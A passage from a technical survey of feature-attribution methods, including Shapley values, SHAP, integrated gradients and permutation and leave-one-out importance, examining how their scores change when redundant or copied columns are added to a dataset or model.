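Without the factor t(1 − t), the integral would be the Shapley interaction index, a standard measure of how two players affect each other's contributions. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the index in this form and interprets positive values as synergy and negative values as redundancy. The sign of the index is a good but imperfect guide to the effect of adding a clone, because the factor t(1 − t) gives most weight to sets containing about half of the features and very little to sets that are nearly empty or full. Two features that complement each other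 in small sets and overlap in medium-sized ones could have a positive index, yet cloning one could still lower the other's Shapley value.

The formula also bounds the change. If v runs from 0 to 1 and never decreases, the interaction lies between −1 and 1. The integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is ⅙, so adding one clone can change any other feature's score by at most ⅙ in either direction. The XOR flip, which rises from ½ to ⅔, and seller B, who drops from ½ to ⅓, reach these limits.

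The result also holds approximately when the copies are imperfect. Han and colleagues consider a seller who disguises k copies with a little noise. If each column adds as much value as before to sets that have no other copy, and at most ε to sets that do, the k + 1 columns together receive at most (k + 1)ε more than exact copies would. Regression weights on near-identical columns can jump to values such as 5 and −4, but Shapley values change only slightly when v changes slightly.

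The coin-flip example from Catav and colleagues, in which the target is f1 AND (f2 OR f3), shows how sharing and interaction combine. With m identical columns for f1, at least one has arrived by time t with probability 1 − (1 − t)ᵐ, and the scores in bits come out as follows:

| Columns identical to f1 | Score of each | Their combined score | Score of f2 and of f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
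| 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

Catav and colleagues report the first and last rows. The top feature, f1, falls to last place only after three copies are added. Most of the fall comes from splitting its score among four identical columns, which together still have 0.59 of the available 0.95 bits. Splitting alone would not have changed the ranking, because a quarter of 0.65 is 0.16, which is still above 0.15. The order changes because f1 also complements f2 and f3, so adding copies of f1 shifts some of its score to them. Someone who noticed that the four columns were identical could add up their scores and recover the right ranking, though the total for f1 would be about a tenth too low.

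### The Berkelmans-Pries score

All of these results hold for any non-decreasing v, and the choice of v decides which features count as complements or substitutes. Pries and colleagues use a dependency function that Berkelmans, Bhulai and colleagues (2022), in *The BP Dependency Function*, designed to measure how strongly a target Y depends on a variable X. For discrete variables it is

Dep(Y|X) = UD(X, Y) / UD(Y, Y), with UD(X, Y) = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ |P(y|x) − P(y)|

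The numerator is how much the probabilities of the target's values change, on average, when someone learns X. The denominator is how much they change when someone learns the target itself, which is the most they can change.

Suppose the target Y is a fair coin flip, and a column X contains the value of Y half of the time and an unrelated fair coin flip the other half, with no indication of which. X then matches Y three times out of four. Learning X changes the probabilities of Y's two outcomes from ½ and ½ to ¾ and ¼, so UD(X, Y) = ¼ + ¼ = ½. Learning Y changes them to 1 and 0, so UD(Y, Y) = ½ + ½ = 1. The dependency of Y on X is the ratio UD(X, Y) / UD(Y, Y) = ½.

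That is also the probability that the column shows the target. Berkelmans and colleagues built the function to have this property, one of eight they require. The dependency should also be 0 exactly when X and Y are independent, be 1 when X determines Y, and never rise when a function is applied to X. In their comparison of common measures, mutual information divided by the entropy of the target came closest to meeting all eight requirements. It gives 0.19 for the column above.

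The Berkelmans-Pries score of a feature X is its Shapley value with v(S) = Dep(Y|S). Discarding a column can't raise the dependency, so v never decreases as features are added, and every score lies between 0 and 1. The score of X is also at least Dep(Y|X)/n, where n is the number of features, because X comes first in 1/n of the orderings. Added columns can't dilute the score below this bound, but the bound falls as n grows.

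Pries and colleagues work out the scores for a target made of three fair coin flips read as a binary number, Y = X1 + 2·X2 + 4·X3, which takes eight equally likely values. Learning one flip leaves four possible values. Each of these rises in probability from ⅛ to ¼ and the other four drop to 0, a total change of 1. Learning the target changes the probabilities by a total of 7/4, so one flip has value 1 ÷ 7/4 = 4/7. Two flips have value 6/7 and all three have value 1. Pries and colleagues also used this dataset and the XOR dataset in a test of 468 methods, including their own.

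Each flip scores ⅓ before X1 is cloned. Afterward, the original and the clone score 0.202 each, and X2 and X3 score 0.298 each. The interaction of X1 and X2 is 6/7 − 4/7 − 4/7 = −2/7 when no other flip is present, and −1/7 when X3 is present. The interaction formula weights and integrates these values to give −1/28, which lowers X2's score from ⅓ to 0.298.

X2's loss is odd because the three flips are independent and each determines a different binary digit of the target. Under mutual information, each flip adds exactly one bit to any set, so there is no interaction, and X2 and X3 would stay at ⅓ of the total while the two copies of X1 would get ⅙ each. The loss comes entirely from the dependency function. Under that function, the first flip added moves the probabilities further than the second, and the second further than the third, so independent pieces of information count as partial substitutes.

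Redundant columns that determine the target cause larger shifts. When Pries and colleagues add one to the dataset with the clone, it scores 0.338, while X1 and its clone fall to 0.148 each and X2 and X3 to 0.183 each. With a second such column, the two score 0.248 each, together nearly half of the total, which stays at 1.

The dependency function also has a weakness that Pries and colleagues point out themselves: it can stay level when a new variable improves prediction. In their example, X1 and X2 are fair coin flips, and the probability that the target is 0 depends on both:

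| | X1 = 0 | X1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X2 = 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| X2 = 1 | ⅝ | ⅞ |

Overall, the target is 0 half of the time. Given only X2, the probability of a 0 is ¼ or ¾, both of which are ¼ away from ½. Adding X1 splits the ¾ into ⅝ and ⅞, which are ⅛ and ⅜ away from ½, so the average distance is still ¼ and the dependency is still ½.

Adding X1 raises mutual information from 0.189 to 0.220 bits and R² from 0.25 to 0.28. The best yes-or-no guess is still right 75% of the time, because probabilities of ⅝ and ⅞ lead to the same guess. X1 therefore helps someone who needs good probabilities, such as an insurer setting a price, but not someone who needs only a yes-or-no guess.

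An unchanged Berkelmans-Pries total does not prove that a new column added no information. X2 alone scores ½. When X1 is added, the total stays at ½, as it would if X1 were redundant, while X2 drops to 0.4375 and X1 gets 0.0625. Pries and colleagues say they are unsure how the problem affects their score, and suggest looking for a different distance or a conditional version of the function.

X1 gets some credit in their example because it predicts the target slightly on its own, but a small change to the probabilities removes that credit. If the probabilities for X2 = 1 stay the same and those for X2 = 0 become ⅜ when X1 = 0 and ⅛ when X1 = 1, X1 is independent of the target. Adding it to X2 still leaves the average distance at ¼, so its score is zero. Yet adding X1 raises the mutual information from 0.189 to 0.251 bits, a gain of a third.

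## Attributions for a fitted model: SHAP and integrated gradients

The Shapley values in the previous section describe a dataset, while SHAP applies the same formula to a fitted model. The effect of adding a column therefore depends on whether an analyst keeps the old model, which ignores the column, or trains a new one that includes it. A method can be perfectly stable in one case and very unstable in the other.

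SHAP explains one prediction at a time. For a row x and a model f, v(S) is the prediction to expect when someone knows only the row's values for the features in S. With no features known, this is the model's average prediction, and with all of them known it is f(x). The attributions therefore sum to the prediction minus the average, which is how *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) interprets efficiency in this setting. The sets in between are harder, because a model can't run with some of its inputs missing. There are two common ways to fill them in:

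- Observational removal averages f over rows that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- Interventional removal keeps the known values and draws the hidden ones from the whole dataset, whatever the known ones are: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Many papers call these "conditional" and "marginal". They agree when the features are independent.

### Adding a column that the model ignores

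Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through the simplest case. X1 is a fair coin flip coded 0 or 1, C is an exact copy of X1, and the model outputs X1. On a row where both columns are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average is ½, leaving a difference of ½ to distribute between X1 and C.

| Known features | v, observational | v, interventional |
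|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | ½ |
| X1 and C | 1 | 1 |

Under interventional removal, knowing C leaves the expected prediction at ½, because X1 is still drawn at random and the model does not use C. C therefore adds nothing in either order, and X1 receives the full ½. Under observational removal, knowing C also determines X1, so whichever column comes first adds ½ and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each receives ¼. As shares of the total, X1 and C receive (1, 0) under interventional removal and (½, ½) under observational removal.

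The interventional result holds for any model that ignores a new column Z. Since f doesn't depend on Z, fixing Z at its observed value does not change any expected prediction, and v(S ∪ {Z}) = v(S) for every S. Z scores zero and every other attribution stays the same, so all four versions of stability hold at once. The proof that they conflict required a feature and its clone to have equal scores. That requirement does not apply here, because X1 and C are interchangeable in the data but not in the model. We can also tell which column is the original from the model, but not from the data alone.

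When SHAP removes variables observationally, adding redundant columns leaves only the total credit unchanged. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) consider a model that uses one input and a table with m columns that each determine that input. They prove that every column receives 1/m of the credit, so the share of the column the model uses shrinks towards zero as m grows.

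An imperfect proxy also gets credit, and the credit can be negative. Let the model's output be X1, and let R be a column the model doesn't use. X1 and R are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Under Mohseni and colleagues' formula, R receives half of the change in the expected prediction when R becomes known. On a row with X1 = 1 and R = −1, knowing R alone lowers the expected prediction from 0 to −0.6, so R receives −0.3 and X1 receives 1.3, up from the 1 it would receive without R. The original total in the previous section couldn't rise this way, because v never decreased when a feature joined. Mohseni and colleagues add that the sign of R's attribution can flip when the correlation in the data changes, even if the model doesn't.

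A column of independent noise should score zero under both rules, but observational removal can give it a nonzero score when computed directly from the training rows. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that continuous measurements rarely repeat. If every value in a row is unique within its column, any one of them identifies the row, so the first column added receives all the attribution. Each of n columns then gets 1/n, including a column of random numbers. Adding one noise column to ten such features would cut every feature's share from 1/10 to 1/11. Sundararajan and Najmi tried treating values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other as equal, but the attributions depended on the width they chose.

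### Arguments for each way of hiding a feature

Sundararajan and Najmi object to crediting features that a model doesn't use. They fitted a lasso model to ten features of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Observational removal still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They argue that if one of the seven were a protected attribute, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model was sensitive to it.

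Kumar and colleagues describe the opposite view, which they attribute to Adler and colleagues. A lender's model might use an applicant's neighbourhood but not their race. If neighbourhood acts as a proxy for race, as in redlining, an auditor may want race to receive some of the attribution. Both sides agree on what observational removal does but disagree about whether an audit should measure which variables the model uses or what information reaches it indirectly.

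Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional removal on causal grounds. They distinguish real-world features from the numbers entered into the program. The entered numbers cause the output, regardless of how the real features affect one another. They therefore measure the effect of one entry by setting it and leaving the others at their usual distribution, which is interventional removal. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with observational removal and used the interventional version as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional version correct and the original definition wrong, and they warn against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately.

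Their paper also explains why observational SHAP can give nonzero attribution to a column the model doesn't use, even though Shapley's theorem guarantees zero to a feature that adds nothing. The guarantee covers only features that never change v, and under observational removal that column does change v.

Engineers met the same problem in sensitivity analysis, which divides the variance of a numerical model's output among its uncertain inputs. They often use Shapley effects, which are Shapley values with R² as the value function. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) favors these scores because they are never negative and sum to one even when inputs are correlated, which makes the inputs easy to rank. But if the output is simply X1, and X2 is an unused input with correlation ρ to X1, then X2 receives ρ²/2, which is 0.18 at ρ = 0.6, as in the previous section's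 table. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call this "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*.

Herin and colleagues think the credit can help someone deciding which inputs matter most, since effects through correlation may be relevant, but misleads someone looking for inputs to ignore. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) calls the credit undesirable without that qualification. Herin and colleagues' alternative divides the variance in proportion to what inputs contribute rather than equally, and gives X2 zero for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1. Their definition of an unused input excludes exact copies, and the same formula gives an input and its clone ½ each. The scores therefore jump from (1, 0) to (½, ½) when a near-copy becomes an exact copy.

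Interventional removal has a different weakness, which redundant variables make worse. Kumar and colleagues consider a model trained on X1, X2 and their product X3. To hide X3 while X1 and X2 are known, the method draws X3 at random, which almost always creates a row where X3 is not the product of the other two. The training data contain no such rows, so the model's predictions on them may have little to do with what it learned. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness to make discriminatory models look fair under SHAP. Their models discriminated on real rows but behaved differently on the artificial ones.

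Observational removal avoids impossible rows, but it requires a conditional distribution for every subset of the features. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and observational removal a "catch-22". *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends interventional removal to explain the model and observational removal to explore relationships in the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defends both as practical options and presents the shared credit under observational removal as a way to reveal hidden dependencies.

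### Refitting the model with a clone

The comparison reverses when the analyst trains a new model. In the running example, y = X1 + X2 and X3 copies X1, so the refitted weights on X1 and X3 can be any pair that sums to 1. Assume that every feature has mean zero. In a linear model, interventional removal gives feature i the attribution

wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of Xᵢ)

because learning the feature's value replaces its average contribution with its actual one, whatever else is known. On a row where X1 and X3 equal 1, their attributions are simply their weights:

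| Weights on X1 and X3 | Interventional attributions | Sum | Mean absolute scores of the pair, added (X1 alone = 1) | Observational attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ |
| (5, −4) | 5, −4 | 1 | 9 | ½, ½ |

Observational removal gives the same answer for all three models because it uses only rows where X3 equals X1, and the models agree on those rows. The answer from interventional removal depends on which weights the fitting procedure happened to produce. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* warns that SHAP may treat perfectly redundant features unequally unless it samples conditionally. The attribution of 5 in the last row depends entirely on artificial rows. With X1 known and X3 hidden, the model's expected output is 5, but its prediction for a real row with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0 is never close to that.

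The attributions for each prediction still sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. But analysts usually rank features by mean absolute SHAP value, which averages the size of a feature's attributions over all rows and ignores their signs, so the total across features is not fixed. With weights of 5 and −4, the attributions of X1 and its copy partly cancel on every row, but their mean absolute values add up to nine times X1's score before the copy was added. X2's score stays the same, but its share of the total falls from 50% to 10%, even though the new model makes the same predictions on real data.

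Under interventional removal, if cloning a feature in a linear model leaves the predictions unchanged, the two copies' mean absolute attributions can't add up to less than the original feature's score. If the copies have weights a and b, the original weight was a + b, and |a| + |b| is never less than |a + b|. The total rises only if a and b have opposite signs. Adding the copies' signed attributions on each row before taking absolute values always restores the original score, but someone has to notice that the columns are copies.

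With observational removal, adding an unused column can change the total of the mean absolute scores even when the model stays fixed. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, the unused column R receives an attribution of 0.3·R and X1 receives X1 − 0.3·R. Their mean absolute values are 0.30 and 0.85 times that of X1's attribution before R was added, so the total grows by about 15%. The total of the Shapley effects doesn't change, because they divide a fixed amount of variance.

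### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is another popular attribution method, mostly for neural networks. It compares an input x with a reference input x′, called the baseline, and follows the straight line between them. Feature i receives

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

where the derivative is taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′) and α runs from 0 to 1. The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′).

If the model doesn't use a column, the derivative with respect to that column is zero everywhere, so its attribution is zero and the other attributions don't change. In a linear model the derivative is always the weight wᵢ, so the attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′). With the average row as the baseline, this equals the interventional SHAP value. The three refitted models again give (½, ½), (1, 0) and (5, −4), and the mean absolute values add up to 1, 1 and 9 times the original.

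In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) explain why this is unsurprising. They class integrated gradients with methods that measure functional relevance, which is how the prediction function responds to an input regardless of the data distribution. They contrast this with conditional relevance, which is zero when a feature provides no information beyond the others. A clone with weight ½ has functional relevance but no conditional relevance.

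For non-linear models the two methods differ, and integrated gradients handles clones better. If X3 equals X1 in both the input and the baseline, the columns remain equal at every point on the straight line from baseline to input. Their combined attribution then depends only on how the output changes when both move together. So if the refitted model agrees with the old one wherever X3 equals X1, the signed group scores are stable, because the pair receives exactly what X1 received alone and the other features keep their attributions.

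For example, suppose the old model computes X1²·X2 and the refitted one computes X1·X2·X3, where X3 is a copy of X1. The baseline is all zeros and the input all ones. Integrated gradients attributes ⅔ to X1 and ⅓ to X2 in the old model, and ⅓ to each feature in the new one, so X1 and X3 together have the same ⅔ that X1 had alone. Sundararajan and Najmi's baseline Shapley method, which replaces hidden features with their baseline values, attributes ½ to each feature in the old model and ⅓ to each in the new one, so cloning X1 raises the combined share of X1 and its copy from ½ to ⅔.

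Integrated gradients doesn't have this advantage for every redundant variable. If X3 is the product of X1 and X2, the line from all zeros to all ones passes through the point where all three equal ½. But X3 must be ¼ when X1 and X2 are ½, so the method evaluates the model at a point that can't occur in the data.

### Experiments with added columns

Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, ran the refitting experiment on synthetic data. They started with two independent features, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and produced yes-or-no labels from a formula that includes the product of the two. A neural network with three hidden layers reached an AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks positives above negatives) of 100%. They then added two redundant columns, each a random linear combination of the original features, and two columns of random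 noise. They kept the same labels and train-test split, and the new network differed only in its wider input layer.

The redundant columns substantially changed the SHAP values, and summing the informative, redundant and noise components didn't recover the first network's values. This is consistent with efficiency, which fixes only the total over all features for each prediction, and the second network may also make slightly different predictions. Barr and colleagues show the results as contour plots without summary numbers. Because they added all four columns at once, the effect of redundancy can't be separated from that of noise in these plots.

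In a related test, they gave the two informative features a covariance of 0.5. The SHAP values shrank, but returned almost to normal when the explainer took its average prediction from the uncorrelated data. They concluded that the network had learned the same thing and that the SHAP values shrank because of the average used for comparison. They reported no similar correction for the redundant columns.

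Mohseni and colleagues ran a larger test on malware detectors. They added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018, a dataset of features from Windows program files, and compared two widely used tree-based learners. With LightGBM, the attribution of 20 features fell 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.06, when one copy of each was added. The copies received 2.26, so the combined total rose by about 6%, although the detector's accuracy didn't change.

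Mohseni and colleagues present the drop as a close match to the 50% that their theorem predicts for two identical columns under observational removal. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment tests refitting. They describe the detectors as fixed, but explain the results by how each learner chooses between duplicate columns when it splits the data, which happens only during training. The loss therefore depends on how the learner distributed its splits. When they added up to 100 copies, the average loss with LightGBM was 44.6%, whereas the theorem predicts that the original's share approaches zero as copies accumulate. They explain that LightGBM uses few or none of the extra copies.

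XGBoost, the other learner, was much less predictable. The average loss of attribution was 37.9% and the median 28.9%. Some groups of features lost more than 80%, while others gained attribution when copies were added. Mohseni and colleagues explain this by the way XGBoost breaks ties between identical columns. Someone comparing the two learners' SHAP plots could easily mistake this effect for a difference in what the learners had learned about malware.

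The removal rule can also determine which method performs best on a benchmark. *TempShap* (2026) tests explanations of time-series forecasts by deleting the values that each method ranks highest. When the test replaced deleted values with an average, a Shapley ranking beat a leave-one-out ranking for every combination of dataset and model. The advantage disappeared when the test filled in deleted values from the remaining ones.

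### A market that pays for features

*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) uses interventional removal to stop sellers from profiting by copying their data. As in Agarwal and colleagues' market, a buyer pays for better forecasts, and Shapley values divide the payment among the sellers. Under observational removal, a seller who adds copies gains at the others' expense, as in the ⅔ and ⅓ example from the previous section.

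Their theorem splits a feature's contribution under observational removal into two parts. The direct effect comes from giving the model the feature's value without changing the distribution of the hidden features. The indirect effect comes from updating that distribution to reflect what the known value implies about the hidden features. Interventional removal keeps only the direct effect. From this they derive what they call strict replication robustness, meaning that a seller who adds copies earns exactly as much as before. They consider this better than merely making copying unprofitable, since a spiteful seller might accept a loss to hurt a competitor.

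The proof requires the fitted model to ignore replicates. Falconer and colleagues define a replicate as the original feature plus random noise, and show that least squares gives the replicate a weight of zero because the noise can only make the forecast worse. Interventional removal then gives the replicate no reward, as it would for any feature the model doesn't use.

An exact copy has no noise, so this step fails. It also fails for nearly exact copies in the market as described, because the model starts from a prior that pulls all weights towards zero, much like ridge regression, and the derivation leaves the prior out. Including it, the weight on a single replicate relative to the weight on its original is, in expectation,

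κ / (κ + T·s²)

where T is the number of rows, s² is the variance of the added noise, and κ is the variance of the target's noise divided by the variance of the prior. With κ = 1, 100 rows and s = 0.1, the replicate gets half the weight of the original. More data would normally shrink the ratio, but the market gradually discounts old observations and brings back the prior. If each step multiplies the weight of past data by 0.99, T never exceeds an effective 100.

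When the copy is exact, s = 0 and the weights are equal. Suppose two sellers offer identical features and one lists hers twice. The model spreads its weight evenly over three identical columns, which are interchangeable even under interventional removal. Each column earns a third of the payment, so the copier again receives ⅔. The guarantee therefore fails when fitting spreads weight evenly over copies. A seller would gain nothing by copying if the other sellers' features were independent of the copied one, at least for a linear model with squared error, but copying is tempting because sellers' data overlap.

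Falconer and colleagues tested the market on simulated hourly output from nine wind farms in South Carolina, covering 2007 to 2013. One farm was the buyer, seeking to forecast its output an hour ahead. Each farm's only feature was its output in the previous hour. The researchers removed two farms because their data were so similar to the buyer's, which left six sellers. The sellers' features reduced the forecast loss by 10.6% on the data used for fitting and by 13.3% on new data.

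One seller then submitted four replicates. Under observational removal, its revenue rose above everyone else's, and four of the other five sellers earned less. Under interventional removal, the replicates earned nothing and the seller's revenue stayed the same. Falconer and colleagues also tried two existing remedies. The first, the Banzhaf value, left the seller's revenue unchanged when it submitted one replicate and reduced it when it submitted more, as Han and colleagues' formula implies. The second, proposed by Agarwal and colleagues, reduces a feature's payment according to its similarity to other features. This made copying unprofitable, but it also penalised farms whose output was naturally similar and left part of the buyer's payment undistributed.

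The results agree with the theory for noisy replicates but don't cover exact copies. The analysis also excluded the two most redundant farms, the sellers whose data would have been hardest for the model to distinguish from the buyer's own.

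## Permutation, leave-one-out and single-variable scores

Shapley values divide a fixed amount, so credit that goes to a new column has to come from the old ones. Three simpler kinds of score have no fixed amount to divide. Permutation importance is the rise in a fitted model's error when someone shuffles one feature's values. Leave-one-out importance is the predictive value lost when someone drops a feature and refits the model, v(F) − v(F without i). A single-variable score, such as a feature's squared correlation with the target, is the value of the feature alone, v({i}). Each feature's score comes from its own separate comparison, and nothing makes the results add up to v(F):

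| Dataset | v(F) | Sum of single-variable scores | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two independent inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR of two coin flips | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Two identical features | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The Shapley value averages a variable's gain over all the positions in which it can join the other variables. A single-variable score uses only the first position, and a leave-one-out score uses only the last. Under diminishing returns, the first gain is the largest and the last is the smallest, so single-variable scores sum to at least v(F) and leave-one-out scores sum to at most v(F). The order is reversed in the XOR dataset, where the flips are useful only together.

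### Permutation importance in a linear model

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 together with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Shuffling a column replaces its value X in each row with a value X′ from a random row. X′ has the same distribution as X but no relation to the rest of the row. If a linear model f gives the column weight w, its error on the row changes from y − f to y − f + w(X − X′). Squaring and averaging gives

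rise in squared error = w² · E[(X − X′)²] + 2w · E[(y − f)(X − X′)]

A least-squares fit leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature, so the second term is zero. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, so the permutation importance is

2 · w² · Var(X)

Replacing the column with its average would increase the error by only w² · Var(X). The other half of the permutation score comes from giving the model wrong values. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, prove the formula for least squares. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, give a more general version for any model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, where a feature's score is twice the variance of its curve.

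In the running example, y = X1 + X2, each feature scores 2. After someone adds the clone X3 = X1 and refits the model, X2 still scores 2, but the scores of X1 and X3 depend on how the fitting procedure splits the weight:

| Weights on X1 and X3 | Scores of X1 and X3 | Their total (X1 alone = 2) | Total with X2 (originally 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | ½, ½ | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 2, 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (5, −4) | 50, 32 | 82 | 84 |

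The pair's permutation importance can rise or fall relative to the original score because the formula squares the weights, whereas its mean absolute SHAP values never fall below the original score.

If m identical columns share a weight w equally, each has weight w/m and gets 1/m² of the original score, so their scores add up to 1/m of the original. For example, ten copies of a blood pressure column would each get a hundredth of the original score, for a total of a tenth. An even split gives the smallest sum of squared weights, so the total can't be lower, but it has no upper limit.

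Noisy copies are less of a problem in theory, because the best possible predictor ignores a noisy copy when it has the clean original, as in the (1, 0) row of the table. Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect trained models to do roughly the same and rely mainly on features that carry unique information.

Shuffling X1 and X3 together, in the same order, removes the dependence on the weights. The prediction then changes by (w₁ + w₃)(X′ − X), and since the weights sum to 1, the pair scores 2 in every row of the table. *Grouped variable importance with random forests and application to multiple functional data* (2014) reports experiments in which this joint score equaled the sum of the individual scores when a group's variables were independent and their effects were additive, and exceeded the sum when the variables were correlated. With weights of 5 and −4, though, the joint score is far smaller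 than the sum, 2 against 82. Hooker and Mentch point out that a joint score can't be calculated from the individual ones, so the analyst has to decide which columns to shuffle together before computing any scores.

### Shuffling creates impossible rows

The score of 82 comes entirely from rows in which X1 and X3 differ, and the data contain no such rows. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. The model's predictions for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

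A random forest can give an irrelevant variable a positive permutation score when that variable is correlated with a relevant one. Suppose the target is x1 plus a little noise, and x2 is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Almost all the training points lie near the diagonal, but shuffling x2 creates points far from it, such as one with a large x1 and a small x2. For such a point, each tree averages training points from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on which feature it split on. Shuffling x2 therefore changes the forest's predictions, and x2 gets a positive score. Neural networks have a related problem, because their predictions vary much more from one training run to the next in regions without data.

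A larger simulation had ten features and 2,000 rows. Five features had a weight of 1 in the true formula, and two of them were correlated at 0.9. In both forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking was correct in a linear model because its fitted weights were close to the true ones and it extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear.

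Conditional permutation avoids the impossible rows by replacing a feature's value with one drawn from its distribution given the other features in the row. In a linear model, the score becomes 2w² times the variance the feature still has once the other features are known. For two jointly normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the remaining variance is 19% of the original.

A clone has no remaining variance, because the only plausible value of X1 in each row is the one X3 already has. The "shuffled" data are therefore identical to the real data. X1 and X3 both score zero whatever their weights, and the total in the running example falls from 4 to 2. Janssen and colleagues object that features with a lot of explanatory power can score zero this way. The method also needs a model of each feature given all the others, which Gregorutti and colleagues consider impractical with several hundred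 features.

Another option is to shuffle the column and then retrain the model, so that it learns to ignore the shuffled values. Hooker and Mentch compared this with ordinary permutation importance in a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation and quite low after retraining. They warn that someone choosing features by the ordinary ranking might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

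### Early results on correlated groups

In *Classification with correlated features* (2011), Toloşi and Lengauer found that random forests and penalised logistic regression become unstable on genomic data, where samples are few and many measurements are highly correlated. Gregorutti and colleagues credit them with observing that a strong predictor in a correlated group can have a lower permutation importance score than a weaker one outside it, and that the scores depend on the size of the group.

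Gregorutti and colleagues then derived both effects. Suppose p features and the target are jointly normal. Each feature has variance 1 and covariance τ with the target, and every pair of features has correlation c. The best linear predictor gives each feature the weight τ/(1 − c + pc), so each one scores

2 · [τ / (1 − c + pc)]²

As c approaches 1, the p scores together approach 1/p of what one feature would score alone, in agreement with the result for copies.

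Their simulations with random forests followed this curve. With τ = 0.7 and c = 0.5, the formula gives each feature a score of 0.44 when there are two features, but only 0.001 when there are 62. The total score falls from 0.87 to 0.06, while the R² of the full set rises from 0.65 to 0.96 if the target has variance 1. The total falls even though the features are not redundant, since each one adds some information.

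These results differ from those of Hooker and Mentch, whose correlated features scored too high, because the two papers hold different things fixed. Gregorutti and colleagues fix each feature's covariance with the target, so a higher correlation between features means smaller weights. Hooker and Mentch fix the true weights, so the scores should stay the same as correlation increases, and any rise is an error of the fitted model.

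Group size can affect which features people select using these scores. In an example from Gregorutti and colleagues, two features have covariance 0.7 with the target and correlation 0.9 with each other, and four independent features have covariance 0.6 with the target. The formula gives 0.27 to each of the pair and 0.72 to each of the others, so the two best predictors rank last. Removing one of the pair and recomputing the scores raises the other to 0.98, which puts it first.

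They therefore recommend recomputing the scores after every removal. They used each procedure to choose five features for classifying land cover in satellite images with 36 highly correlated measurements per example. The error rate was 13% with recomputed scores and 48% with the initial ranking.

### Leave-one-out importance

In the running example, with R² as the value function, X1 and X2 each score ½ before cloning. After cloning, X1 and its clone X3 both score zero because each makes the other unnecessary. X2 still scores ½, so the total drops from 1 to ½.

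Adding a variable Z that contributes nothing to the full feature set F can never raise the total of the leave-one-out scores. Z itself scores zero. Each existing feature i now scores v(F) minus the value of the set that has Z but lacks i, and including Z cannot lower that set's value. If Z is uninformative, no score changes. The surcharge column in the parcel dataset is the worst case, because the model can do without any one of surcharge, weight and size when it has the other two. Every feature then scores zero, although together they predict the target perfectly.

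Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that a leave-one-out importance of zero is technically correct for a feature with a perfect substitute, but they worry that users will take it to mean that the target doesn't depend on the feature. They still prefer leave-one-out importance to Shapley values because it simply measures the increase in prediction error without the feature. It also requires only one extra model per feature, while accurate Shapley values can require thousands.

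Their modification corrects for correlation in linear models. There, the rise in squared error from dropping a feature is its squared weight times the part of its variance that the other features can't explain. Dividing by that unexplained variance leaves the squared weight:

modified score = (rise in squared error without the feature) / (variance of the feature that the others leave unexplained)

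In the earlier example, adding a copy of X with measurement error of standard deviation 0.1 cut X's ordinary score from 1 to about 0.01. The copy leaves only about 0.01 of X's variance unexplained, so X's modified score is still 1. The copy scores zero, which satisfies every version of stability.

This holds for the true distribution, but in a sample the modified score is as hard to estimate as the regression weight. With 100 rows and noise of standard deviation 1 in the target, the weight on X has a standard error of about 1, so a score of 0 or 4 would be unsurprising. For an exact clone, the formula gives 0/0.

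In non-linear models the modified score still depends on correlation. Verdinelli and Wasserman also define a "decorrelated" score, which is the value leave-one-out importance would have if the feature were independent of the others and the target depended on the features exactly as before. In a linear model this is again the squared weight. They advise against relying on it, for two reasons:

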